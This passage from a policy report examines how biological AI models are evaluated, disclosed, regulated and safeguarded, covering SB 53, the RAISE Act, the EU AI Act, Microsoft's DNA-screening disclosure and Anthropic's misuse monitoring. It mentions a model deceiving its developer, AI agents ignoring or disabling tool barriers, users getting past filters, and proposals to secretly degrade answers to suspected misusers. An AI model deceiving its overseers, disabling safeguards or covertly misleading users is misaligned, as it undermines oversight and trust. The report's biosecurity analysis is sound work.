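Here n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between the model's rank for a mutation and the laboratory's. Suppose the model ranks five mutations 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the laboratory ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ is 1 when the two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

If filtering lowered the score for viral proteins from 0.5 to 0.1 and left the score for other proteins at 0.5, it would have removed the ability the developers meant to remove and little else. Filtering does make models worse at tasks of this kind. The test is also safe, because it uses existing measurements. But it covers the model as released, and researchers later found that people can partly restore what filtering removes. A good result is therefore more reassuring for a model on a controlled service than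 for one with open weights.

Outsiders seldom check a model's safeguards before release. Hanke and colleagues say developers generally add safeguards case by case, with no external testing to confirm that they work. Independent researchers examined Evo 2's filtering only after the model was available for anyone to download.

Few groups document any safeguards for their biological models. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 biological models in its database had a documented safeguard, and that about six of those relied on filtered training data. The database also includes 38 models trained on GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences, so at least about 20 of those had no documented safeguard. Some may not have needed one, for instance if they only sort variants into families.

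The scientists who used Evo 2 to write whole virus genomes took a different kind of precaution by choosing a safe target. They designed bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people, and they used a model whose builders had already left out other viral data. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, notes that 16 of the 285 designs they made were viable, and that several were different enough from known viruses that they could plausibly count as new species. The choice of target made the experiment itself fairly safe, but it does less to reduce the risk from the method. Hanke and colleagues say the method has raised concern because others could try something similar with small viruses that might cause a pandemic.

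### What outsiders find when they score the tools

For their Global Risk Index, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 leading tools themselves rather than relying on builders to recognise a danger. They sorted the tools by what they do and scored the capabilities of concern from "very low" to "critical". They rated 13 tools (23%) Red, and the share of potentially dangerous tools that were fully open corresponds to eight of those 13. The 23% isn't an estimate for the whole field, because they surveyed only leading tools.

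The index is indirect evidence about builders' awareness. If most builders had noticed danger and acted on it, the riskiest tools should have been harder to get than the others, but the survey found no such pattern. Some builders may have failed to recognise the danger. Others may have recognised it but decided that the benefits were greater, or shared everything because a funder or journal expected it. The ratings can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

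The survey recommends that developers and funders use the scoring before they build or pay for a tool. Hanke and colleagues caution that the scoring was meant for finished tools, and that nobody has yet worked out how well it works for tools still being planned. The scoring may also miss abilities that a tool's builders never described. RAND's newer observatory of biological tools relies on reviews of published literature, and Aharony warns that a catalogue "cannot necessarily tell us what the model enables."

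### Why is it so hard to test these models?

Nobody can say with confidence what a new protein will do just by reading its sequence, whereas a person with the right training can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues call this an evaluation bottleneck. To find out what the protein does, researchers often have to order the DNA, make the protein and test it in a laboratory. If the design is hazardous, they will have made a hazardous protein in the process.

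Relying on computer tests alone can lead researchers to overestimate danger. Researchers have used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern in ways that got past existing DNA-screening software. The software needed updating, but Hanke and colleagues report that such redesigned proteins weren't active enough in laboratory tests.

Small laboratory tests can mislead in the other direction. In the bacteriophage work, 5.6% of the designs were viable. If each design has the same independent chance of working, an evaluator who tested only ten would have had a 56% chance of seeing none succeed, and might have concluded that the model couldn't design a virus. The evaluator would have needed about 52 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Few university groups could afford that for a safety check, even with harmless viruses.

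One safe alternative is to test a model against past data. Aharony cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020, which predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in a key part of the virus that causes COVID-19. Those mutations had already occurred naturally, so nobody had to make anything to check the predictions. The method suits models like the student's, which predict how a virus might change next. It is much less useful for testing the models that worry people most, which design things that have never evolved.

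Even a test on a computer can produce dangerous knowledge. An attacker would be interested in a list of the mutations that a model ranks as most harmful, even if no one had confirmed it, and in a public ranking of which models do best at such tasks. Epoch AI faced a mild version of this problem when it published its database, so it removed the details of each model's safeguards and offered them on request to people with a legitimate reason to see them. Aharony, who wants much more testing, accepts that some results should stay restricted and that some questions may not be worth answering.

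Aharony also thinks very few people can do this work, because the field is so young that its specialists are still in training or earning large salaries in industry. Builders can't use model size as a quick substitute for testing, since larger biological models don't consistently do better than smaller ones. She is unsure how big the gap in knowledge is, and thinks closing it might take one experiment or a whole new field.

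### When an agent operates the tool

Many biological models run from a command line, need carefully prepared input and return numbers that mean little to an outsider, so a builder may reasonably decide that a model is safe to publish because only a handful of specialists could use it. AI agents, language models that can plan and carry out tasks with other software, weaken this protection. An agent could help a beginner use these models without knowing any new biology. The Frontier Model Forum lists what it could do: choose a suitable tool, prepare the input, write the missing code, fix errors and explain the output.

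Much of the list in the Forum's brief is informed opinion, because the brief draws on consultation with experts and the Forum represents companies that sell such agents. But it does cite some experiments. In tests that RAND published in June 2026, agents could already handle the first steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. RAND work from July suggests that barriers in a tool's own software are unlikely to be enough on their own to keep agents from misusing it, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

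An assessment of the tool alone would miss all of this. Wang and colleagues try to account for it by rating the whole system in which a protein model works:

| Level | What the system does | Risk, in their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes basic predictions without extra training | Low to moderate |
| 2 | Predicts complex properties, such as immune escape | Moderate |
| 3 | Designs new sequences for a chosen function | High |
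| 4 | Designs sequences and learns from each round of experiments | Very high |
| 5 | Runs design, production and testing in an automated laboratory | Extremely high |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment, not on measurements. Still, the ratings show how a model can become part of something riskier without any change to its weights. A modest predictor that is level 1 at release could become part of a level 5 system that someone else builds.

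Much of the difference is speed. If 5% of designs work, a person who tests ten a day finds a working one every other day, while a robotic laboratory that tests 2,000 a day finds 100. Wang and colleagues estimate from results on one small protein that automated, AI-guided laboratories could find thousands of working designs a day. Finding working designs for a whole virus would be far harder, and few attackers have a robotic laboratory.

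Builders can't foresee every AI agent that will run their tool. The Forum thinks some large AI companies are well placed to test agents and tools together, and to monitor how their own agents use such tools, though it accepts that they can't monitor biological tools in general. These companies also can't see what happens when someone runs an open-weight agent on a private computer. If the builders' case for safety depends on the tool being hard to use, they can test this before release by giving the tool to a current agent with a harmless task and seeing whether a beginner gets a usable answer.

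## What should be reported, to whom and when

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model has to decide whom to tell and how much. If the developer stays silent, nobody else can prepare. But a detailed warning may be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and even a vague warning can alert attackers to an approach they hadn't considered.

Governments, companies that can fix a weakness, other developers and the public can each act on a biosecurity risk in different ways, so they need different details at different times. Writing a single report for all of them makes it harder to decide what to disclose and when.

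### Four audiences

Suppose a company is preparing to release a protein-design model, and its tests suggest that the model can design harmful proteins that DNA sellers' screening software won't recognise.

Government officials need to know what the model can do, how strong the evidence is, when the company plans to release it and what safeguards it will have. They need this early enough to ask for changes or prepare defences. Few officials need the designs themselves, but a government laboratory that wants to repeat the tests will. The company should send the designs through a secure channel, because ordinary official documents may become public if somebody requests them.

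DNA sellers need examples that their screening software missed and enough explanation to fix it, ideally months before the release, because they can't do much with a general warning. They don't need the model or instructions for producing more examples. The company releasing the model should give each seller only its own results, since a table comparing sellers would show an attacker where to place an order.

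Other developers need to know what kind of model has the ability and how to test for it. Naming the training data responsible is riskier, because it could help a malicious developer build the same ability on purpose as well as help a careful one leave the data out. The company could share its test methods widely and discuss the data only with developers it trusts, though small university groups would then probably learn the least.

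The public would bear much of the risk, so it should know whether the company tested the model, who checked the tests, what the testers concluded and how the company responded. The public doesn't need working examples, and it shouldn't hear about a specific weakness while DNA sellers are still fixing it.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each person who receives the designs has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with a hundred. But a company could use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, so someone outside the company should be able to check the reason for the secrecy and say when it should end.

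### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union (EU) have laws requiring some developers to report on the dangers of their models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the final text of New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

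| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million ("large" developers) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
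| Before release | A public transparency report, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments | The same, and large developers also file a statement of their ownership and contacts | A safety framework and a report on the model, both for the EU's AI Office |
| What counts as an incident | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The same | Death or serious harm to health, serious cybersecurity breaches, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious damage to property or the environment |
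| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
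| How biological risk appears | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of four risks that signatories must always assess |

New York copied much of its law from California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, identifies New York's shorter reporting deadline as a marked difference. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Under the European Code, reasonable suspicion that a model caused serious disruption to infrastructure is enough to start the reporting period, according to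 ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. The million-dollar American fines apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a big enough model would have to report incidents in both states, but it would not face these fines for failing to report.

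The laws in California and New York both include some protection against information hazards. Developers may cut material from their public reports to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, and officials will publish only anonymised yearly summaries of them, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

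The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer doesn't have to show any outsider what it cut from its transparency report. A company could remove an awkward result, cite public safety and keep the original in its own files. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company would be taking a legal risk if the edited report was misleading, but someone would first have to discover the omission. The EU goes further with safety frameworks by requiring developers to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

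Neither California nor New York requires anyone to warn a DNA seller or another developer. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's may pass them to other government bodies. Signatories of the European Code recognise that they may need to share safety information with companies that build on their models, but this is a general principle with no deadline. A developer that wants a weakness fixed will usually have to contact the affected companies itself.

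### Incidents and capabilities

All three systems require prompt reports of incidents. They do much less to make developers report dangerous capabilities that they find in testing, before anyone has used those capabilities to cause harm.

Suppose a large company's tests show on 1 March that a new model could give beginners expert-level help with a known biological weapon. The company adds filters and releases the model on 1 June. On 1 September it learns that a user got past the filters and carried out an attack with the model's help, killing 60 people. The company must report this to New York by 4 September, the EU's AI Office by 11 September and California by 16 September. If people are still in danger, both states also require it to alert an appropriate authority, such as a public-safety agency, within 24 hours.

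The March result did not trigger any of these deadlines. The company had to publish a summary of its risk assessment in both states by 1 June, and send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the European market. State officials might have heard something in the spring, because both states require large companies to send them summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use, normally every three months. But a company could reasonably read that requirement as covering only its own staff and systems, and leave out what outsiders might do with the model after release.

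In both states, developers must promptly report an incident that hasn't hurt anyone only if a model deceived its developer outside a test and demonstrably raised catastrophic risk. They don't have to promptly report a model just because it can explain to a beginner how to make a weapon.

The European Code comes closer to a duty to report capabilities. In their frameworks, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached, and give their reasons. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This could give the AI Office warning before the model exists. Signatories must also review their frameworks after "near misses" that suggest a model's risk is unacceptable, and send the AI Office any updated version within five business days.

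Incident reports are particularly ill-suited to biological attacks. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading while the developer writes its report, and investigators may need months to learn that the attacker used AI. If an outbreak begins in January and the developer learns of its model's role in October, a report filed within days would meet every deadline but come too late to help the people already infected.

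A duty to report capabilities also has drawbacks. The test results for language models show that a high score is often weak evidence of real danger, so officials could receive many false alarms. Developers might also test less if they had to report every worrying result to the government.

The duty to report could be tied to decisions that companies already make. The law could require a company to tell a designated office, in confidence and within 72 hours, whenever it concludes that a model has crossed one of the company's own biological thresholds or that it can no longer rule this out. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to report Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI would have had to report ChatGPT agent. A company that set its thresholds too high would still have to report once a model reached them, but a company with no thresholds would have no duty to report unless the law set some.

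Developers would also need assurance that a report wouldn't count against them. The European Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but says the principle may not hold in practice. This assurance would matter even more for reports about capabilities, because the developer would be reporting a problem that nobody else could see. The Code also notes that by the time a company learns of an incident, the evidence of what led to it is often scattered or overwritten, so developers should save test results and the reasons for their decisions from the start.

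Lawyers could still argue about what counts as a catastrophic risk. Both states exclude information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the sceptics' test of marginal risk, and it sensibly covers a chatbot that repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether it also covers a chatbot that combines public fragments from fifty papers into one clear answer that wasn't available in a similar form anywhere else.

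### Would any of these laws reach a university?

The doctoral student with the immune-escape model would have no duty to report under SB 53. Her model isn't general, since she built it to predict one thing, and it is far too small. Even ESM3, one of the largest protein models, took only about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of California's threshold.

She would fall outside New York's law for the same reasons, and if she studied there she would also be exempt. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (Public.Law, 2026), the law doesn't apply to the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. For now the exemption matters little for biological models, because the size limit already excludes them. It would matter if a group of universities trained a model as large as a company's main language model.

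The EU's AI Act exempts models that people build and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development," as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* explains that the exemption exists because the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* stresses that both the development and the use must be solely for research.

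A student who posts her model's weights for anyone to download may find it hard to meet this condition, because a drug company could use them in a commercial product. She could argue that she released the model only for research, especially if her licence forbade commercial use. A separate exemption covers research and testing only before a model goes on the market, so it wouldn't help her after release.

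She may not need either exemption, because the Act's reporting duties for models apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model that predicts viral mutations isn't general-purpose. A large biological model that can do many tasks is a slightly harder case, but the Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Most biological models do neither. Removing the research exemption would therefore change very little for university biologists.

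The rest of the recital, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, says that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. For a biologist, that means the voluntary codes, which set no deadlines and designate no office to receive reports.

California's legislators wrote that another law might be needed if smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, came to pose significant catastrophic risk, but they were thinking of general models. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the existing law's definitions. Even if legislators lowered the computing threshold a hundredfold, the law wouldn't cover a specialised model, because it would still apply only to models "designed for generality of output."

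The student's duty to report is moral rather than legal, and she has to decide for herself whom to tell. She should tell her university and her funder before she releases anything. If her model predicts escape much better than existing tools do, she should also tell public-health officials and vaccine makers, who could use the warning. None of them needs her to publish a ranked list of the worst mutations. A funder could require reporting as a condition of the grant, which would be quicker than waiting for a legislature to act.

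### What a public report should contain

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement, but a few vague sentences might be enough. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what a useful report would contain. They came from research and testing organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

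The standard covers question sets and similar tests of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which ask a developer to disclose the following:

- **Relevance:** which attacker and which ability the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Construction and marking:** how many questions there were, how the developer produced and checked the marking scheme, and how often human markers agreed.
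- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- **Results:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty in them and the number of runs.
- **Comparison:** who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there weren't any.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, what the developer expects from models in the near future, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

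Each criterion is scored as one point, half a point or zero. Not all 28 apply to every test, because some are alternatives. A test marked by experts and compared with human scores has to meet 23.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for each criterion. In one, a developer has agreed in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would lead to more tests. Readers therefore know the developer didn't choose the 60% threshold after seeing the result.

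The standard lets a developer leave dangerous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that body. Readers then know that somebody outside the company has seen the details. In sample questions, the developer can black out the pathogen and the method but leave the structure of the question, the length of the answer and a note on how hard the question was compared with the rest. Outside review would close the gap in the American laws, which let a company cut material and show it to nobody. It depends on a body with enough expert staff and enough independence to refuse to sign the statement.

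McCaslin and colleagues say that many published reports omit basic facts about how the company ran its tests and how the results led to its conclusions. Some state that a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. Others give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed an existing test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This probably made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless the company documents the change well.

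These faults resemble those that Ho and Berg found in 2025, when Anthropic published a threshold for a trial but not the range of possible scores. STREAM would only partly have prevented that case, because its first version covers question sets and offers only preliminary guidance on trials with people. That guidance is the part of the standard that most needs extending, because trials are usually more informative than question sets.

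STREAM grades the report, not the test. A company could describe a bad test perfectly and get full marks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the score to judge whether a model is safe. Even so, readers can identify a bad test only if the company describes it properly. The burden looks modest, since developers can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences and the standard comes with a three-page template. A university group could also adopt parts of the standard, such as naming the ability it tested, the exact model version and the result that would have made the group delay release.

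### How Microsoft reported a weakness in DNA screening

Public reports usually come out when a model is released, but some discoveries have to stay private for much longer. In late 2023, a team led by Microsoft scientists Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz began testing whether publicly available protein-design tools could help people get dangerous DNA orders past screening. The team found that the tools could, because much of the screening software missed many redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern.

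The team treated this the way computer-security researchers treat a newly found software flaw. They privately warned the people who could do something about it, rather than announcing it publicly. These were government officials and the companies that sell DNA or make the screening software. Staff from several of the companies joined the project and later co-authored the paper.

The software makers then upgraded their tools, which went on to catch an average of about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work. Hanke and colleagues cite this result as evidence that developers can update screening to cope with such designs. The remaining 3% is a reason to keep improving the software, but the weakness was much smaller by the time most people heard of it.

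*Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the work began. The public version explains the problem, the repair and how well the repair works. It leaves out the most sensitive data and code, which a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds for the team. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and approved users sign an agreement. Microsoft funded IBBIS to keep the service running. The plan allows for releasing material later if it stops being dangerous.

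Each audience got roughly what it needed. The team warned officials and DNA companies early, gave the companies the details for a repair, and told the public the conclusion once the worst of the problem was over. Other scientists can still check the work, which they couldn't do if the team had destroyed the data.

The two-year delay was itself risky, because the design tools were public and anyone could have found the same weakness. Suppose the chance of a malicious person finding it was 2% a month. The chance would then be about 22% over 12 months and about 38% over 24. Delay makes sense only while people are making progress on a repair. Computer-security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. A fixed deadline would be dangerous in biology if no repair existed, but a neutral body could review the case every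 few months and decide whether secrecy was still justified.

The procedure also worked because a fairly small number of organisations made the screening software, and they were easy to contact and able to fix it. If a model can design a more contagious virus, there may be nobody to send a fix to, and vaccines take much longer to develop than software updates. Microsoft also had money, lawyers and access to senior officials. A university group that made the same discovery might not know whom to call, so a permanent office that accepts such reports from anyone, about any kind of model, would probably help small groups most.

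### The employee who disagrees

All of this assumes the developer wants to report. Suppose a biologist who tests models at a large Californian company thinks the newest one is much more dangerous than the company's public report suggests. Her managers have listened to her concerns and decided to release it anyway.

California's SB 53 protects a researcher whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Her employer can't punish her for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law on frontier models or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require her to show that anyone has broken a law.

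The company also can't use a contract to stop her from making such a report. Confidentiality terms have been an obstacle in this industry. In 2024 OpenAI dropped terms that had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. SB 53 leaves ordinary confidentiality agreements in place for everything else, so she still can't publish the company's trade secrets.

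Large developers must also let such employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update an employee who reports on the investigation every month. At least every three months, they must tell officers and directors about these reports, except any officer or director the employee has accused. If the company dismisses an employee who made a report, she has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

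Her main difficulty may be the evidence. Existing tests don't settle how much a model helps an attacker, and experts disagree about it, so a company could say that she has found a scientific disagreement rather than a specific danger. But she needs only reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. STREAM's criterion on disagreements would help, because if the company had to publish the fact that some of its testers objected, she might not need to go to the attorney general.

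The final RAISE Act contains no protection for employees, so workers in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including contractors and former staff, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act itself. The Code of Practice leaves those rights intact. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. But because the directive only covers breaches, a European tester who reports that her company left a known risk out of its report to the AI Office has a strong claim to protection, while she may have none if the company disclosed the risk, followed every procedure and decided to accept it.

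California's protections also have gaps. The new rules don't cover a biologist on a product team whose job doesn't include safety. She has to use the state's older whistleblower law, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) summarises as protecting people who report violations of the law. Outside testers and contractors may know as much about a model's dangers as anyone, but they aren't employees. The new rules also concern general models, so if a safety employee warned the attorney general about a large company's narrow tool for designing viruses, the tool could fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

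SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they report to someone on a short list. The list excludes journalists, which is reasonable for technical details that could help an attacker but harder to justify for the bare fact that a company ignored its testers. It also excludes the DNA companies that might be able to fix the problem. A Californian doctoral student who warned one of them about her supervisor's model would get no protection, even if her warning led to a fix.

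## What should happen once a dangerous capability is found

After a developer finds a dangerous capability and tells the right people, someone has to decide what to do with the model. The six main choices are listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | Who usually decides | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with safeguards | Much careless and unskilled misuse | Monitoring, and refusals of honest requests | The developer | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights |
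| Limit to checked users | Use by strangers | Staff to check users, and honest scientists who fail the checks | The developer or host, sometimes with the user's employer | Yes, unless users have downloaded the weights |
| Delay | Misuse until the release date | Later benefits, and perhaps a lead over rivals | The developer, or a funder or regulator with the power to insist | Yes |
| Withhold | Misuse by outsiders, unless someone steals the weights | Nearly all the public benefit | The same | Yes |
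| Delete | Theft, or a later change of mind | The model and the money spent on it | The developer | Only by training it again |
| Never train | The existence of this model | All its benefits, and the chance to learn whether the fear was justified | The developer, a reviewer or a funder | Yes, by training it later |

The least restrictive response to a dangerous capability can be the hardest to reverse, because developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, it makes sense to start with strict restrictions and relax them later.

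Deleting a model's weights doesn't prevent others from rebuilding it. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that a skilled person with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent. If a laboratory deletes the weights but publishes the code and data, the main remaining obstacle is the cost of training. Deletion makes most sense when the owner can't protect the weights and has no safe use for them. Otherwise, keeping the model lets people who work on defences study it.

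Developers who find a dangerous capability in a model can decide not to train a successor, or at least leave out the data that made the model dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative supports scientists who want managed access for the riskiest data on human pathogens, which would also make it harder for other people to train such a model. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND calls for large new datasets to help cure diseases. She also wants tiered access, so that only legitimate scientists get the most easily misused data. These restrictions could slow the work of biologists, who are used to sharing data freely.

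### A company's hosted model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The protections against misuse included classifiers, which are AI models trained to recognise dangerous content. They checked users' questions and Claude's answers in real time and could block an answer. Anthropic aimed the classifiers at a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so most users would never notice them.

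Other ASL-3 measures protected the weights, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic required two people to approve access to the weights, controlled which software could run on its machines, and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The speed limit works because the weights are large. If they took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and terrorist groups, but didn't claim that they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

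Other large developers use similar methods. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), every member company's safety framework mentioned training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring questions and answers automatically. Only some mentioned watching accounts over time, releasing a model in stages or blocking users in sanctioned countries. The Forum also lists experimental ideas, such as teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, or secretly giving slower or worse answers to users suspected of misuse. Both could mislead an honest scientist, a serious fault in a research tool.

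Companies have since extended their restrictions to more of biology. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons, because its tests showed that the models of the time couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company says it can't rule this out for its current models, so Claude Fable 5 blocks a wide range of biology questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Axios reports that protein design and other research biology are not generally available in Anthropic's most capable model. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has said that the bioweapon classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some models.

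### What monitoring can and can't settle

A company that hosts a model can see how people use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and didn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

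In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform later began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

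In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company believes gave mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on how pox viruses evade immunity. Nothing blocked it, because the project explicitly aimed to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly without interruption, because the classifiers screened for known weapons and these were new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep its descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished discoveries.

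Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. It reported that most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for misuse, although Scripps News described the roughly 35 efforts as potentially concerning.

Monitoring can show what people asked for, and sometimes that they hid their location, but not what they intended. Scientists may not even know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

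Dangerous users are also very rare, which makes them hard to pick out. A service might have ten million users, ten of whom want to make a weapon. A monitor that catches all ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. If the company banned everyone flagged, about 999 in every 1,000 banned users would be innocent. People therefore have to review the alarms, and they need more information than the conversation contains.

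In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules about where people may use Claude. Breaking those rules is easier to prove than a dangerous purpose, but the bans don't show what the company would do about the same research in a country it serves. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Its cases are good evidence that classifiers alone aren't enough, but weaker evidence that trusted-user programmes would work, because several of these scientists probably had genuine credentials.

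A model's abilities can also spread without anyone stealing its weights. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have used its models' answers without permission to train their own models, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. According to Anthropic's research, this kind of training can help pass on dangerous biological ability even when few of the answers concern biology, but it doesn't pass on the original model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders can't easily check its figures.

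Releasing a hosted model with safeguards is reasonable when the danger is easy to describe, such as help with a known weapon. Limiting access to vetted users is better for an ability such as protein design, where legitimate and harmful requests can look the same. A company should withhold the model if testers keep getting past the safeguards or if it can't protect the weights.

### An open-weight general model

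A developer that discovers a danger after publishing a model's weights can take down its download page, warn people and offer a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. It therefore has to test for dangers before release, including those an attacker could create by training the model further.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight language models, in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at tasks relevant to biological threats. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than open-weight models that other developers had already published. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger, and published the weights.

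OpenAI was right to test the most dangerous version of the model it could make, and comparing that version with o3 gave the company a fixed standard. The comparison with other public models is less reassuring, because the danger can grow gradually if every developer is allowed to release a model slightly more capable than the best public one.

OpenAI couldn't test gpt-oss with tools that didn't exist yet. Someone could connect the model to a new protein-design tool years after OpenAI finished its tests.

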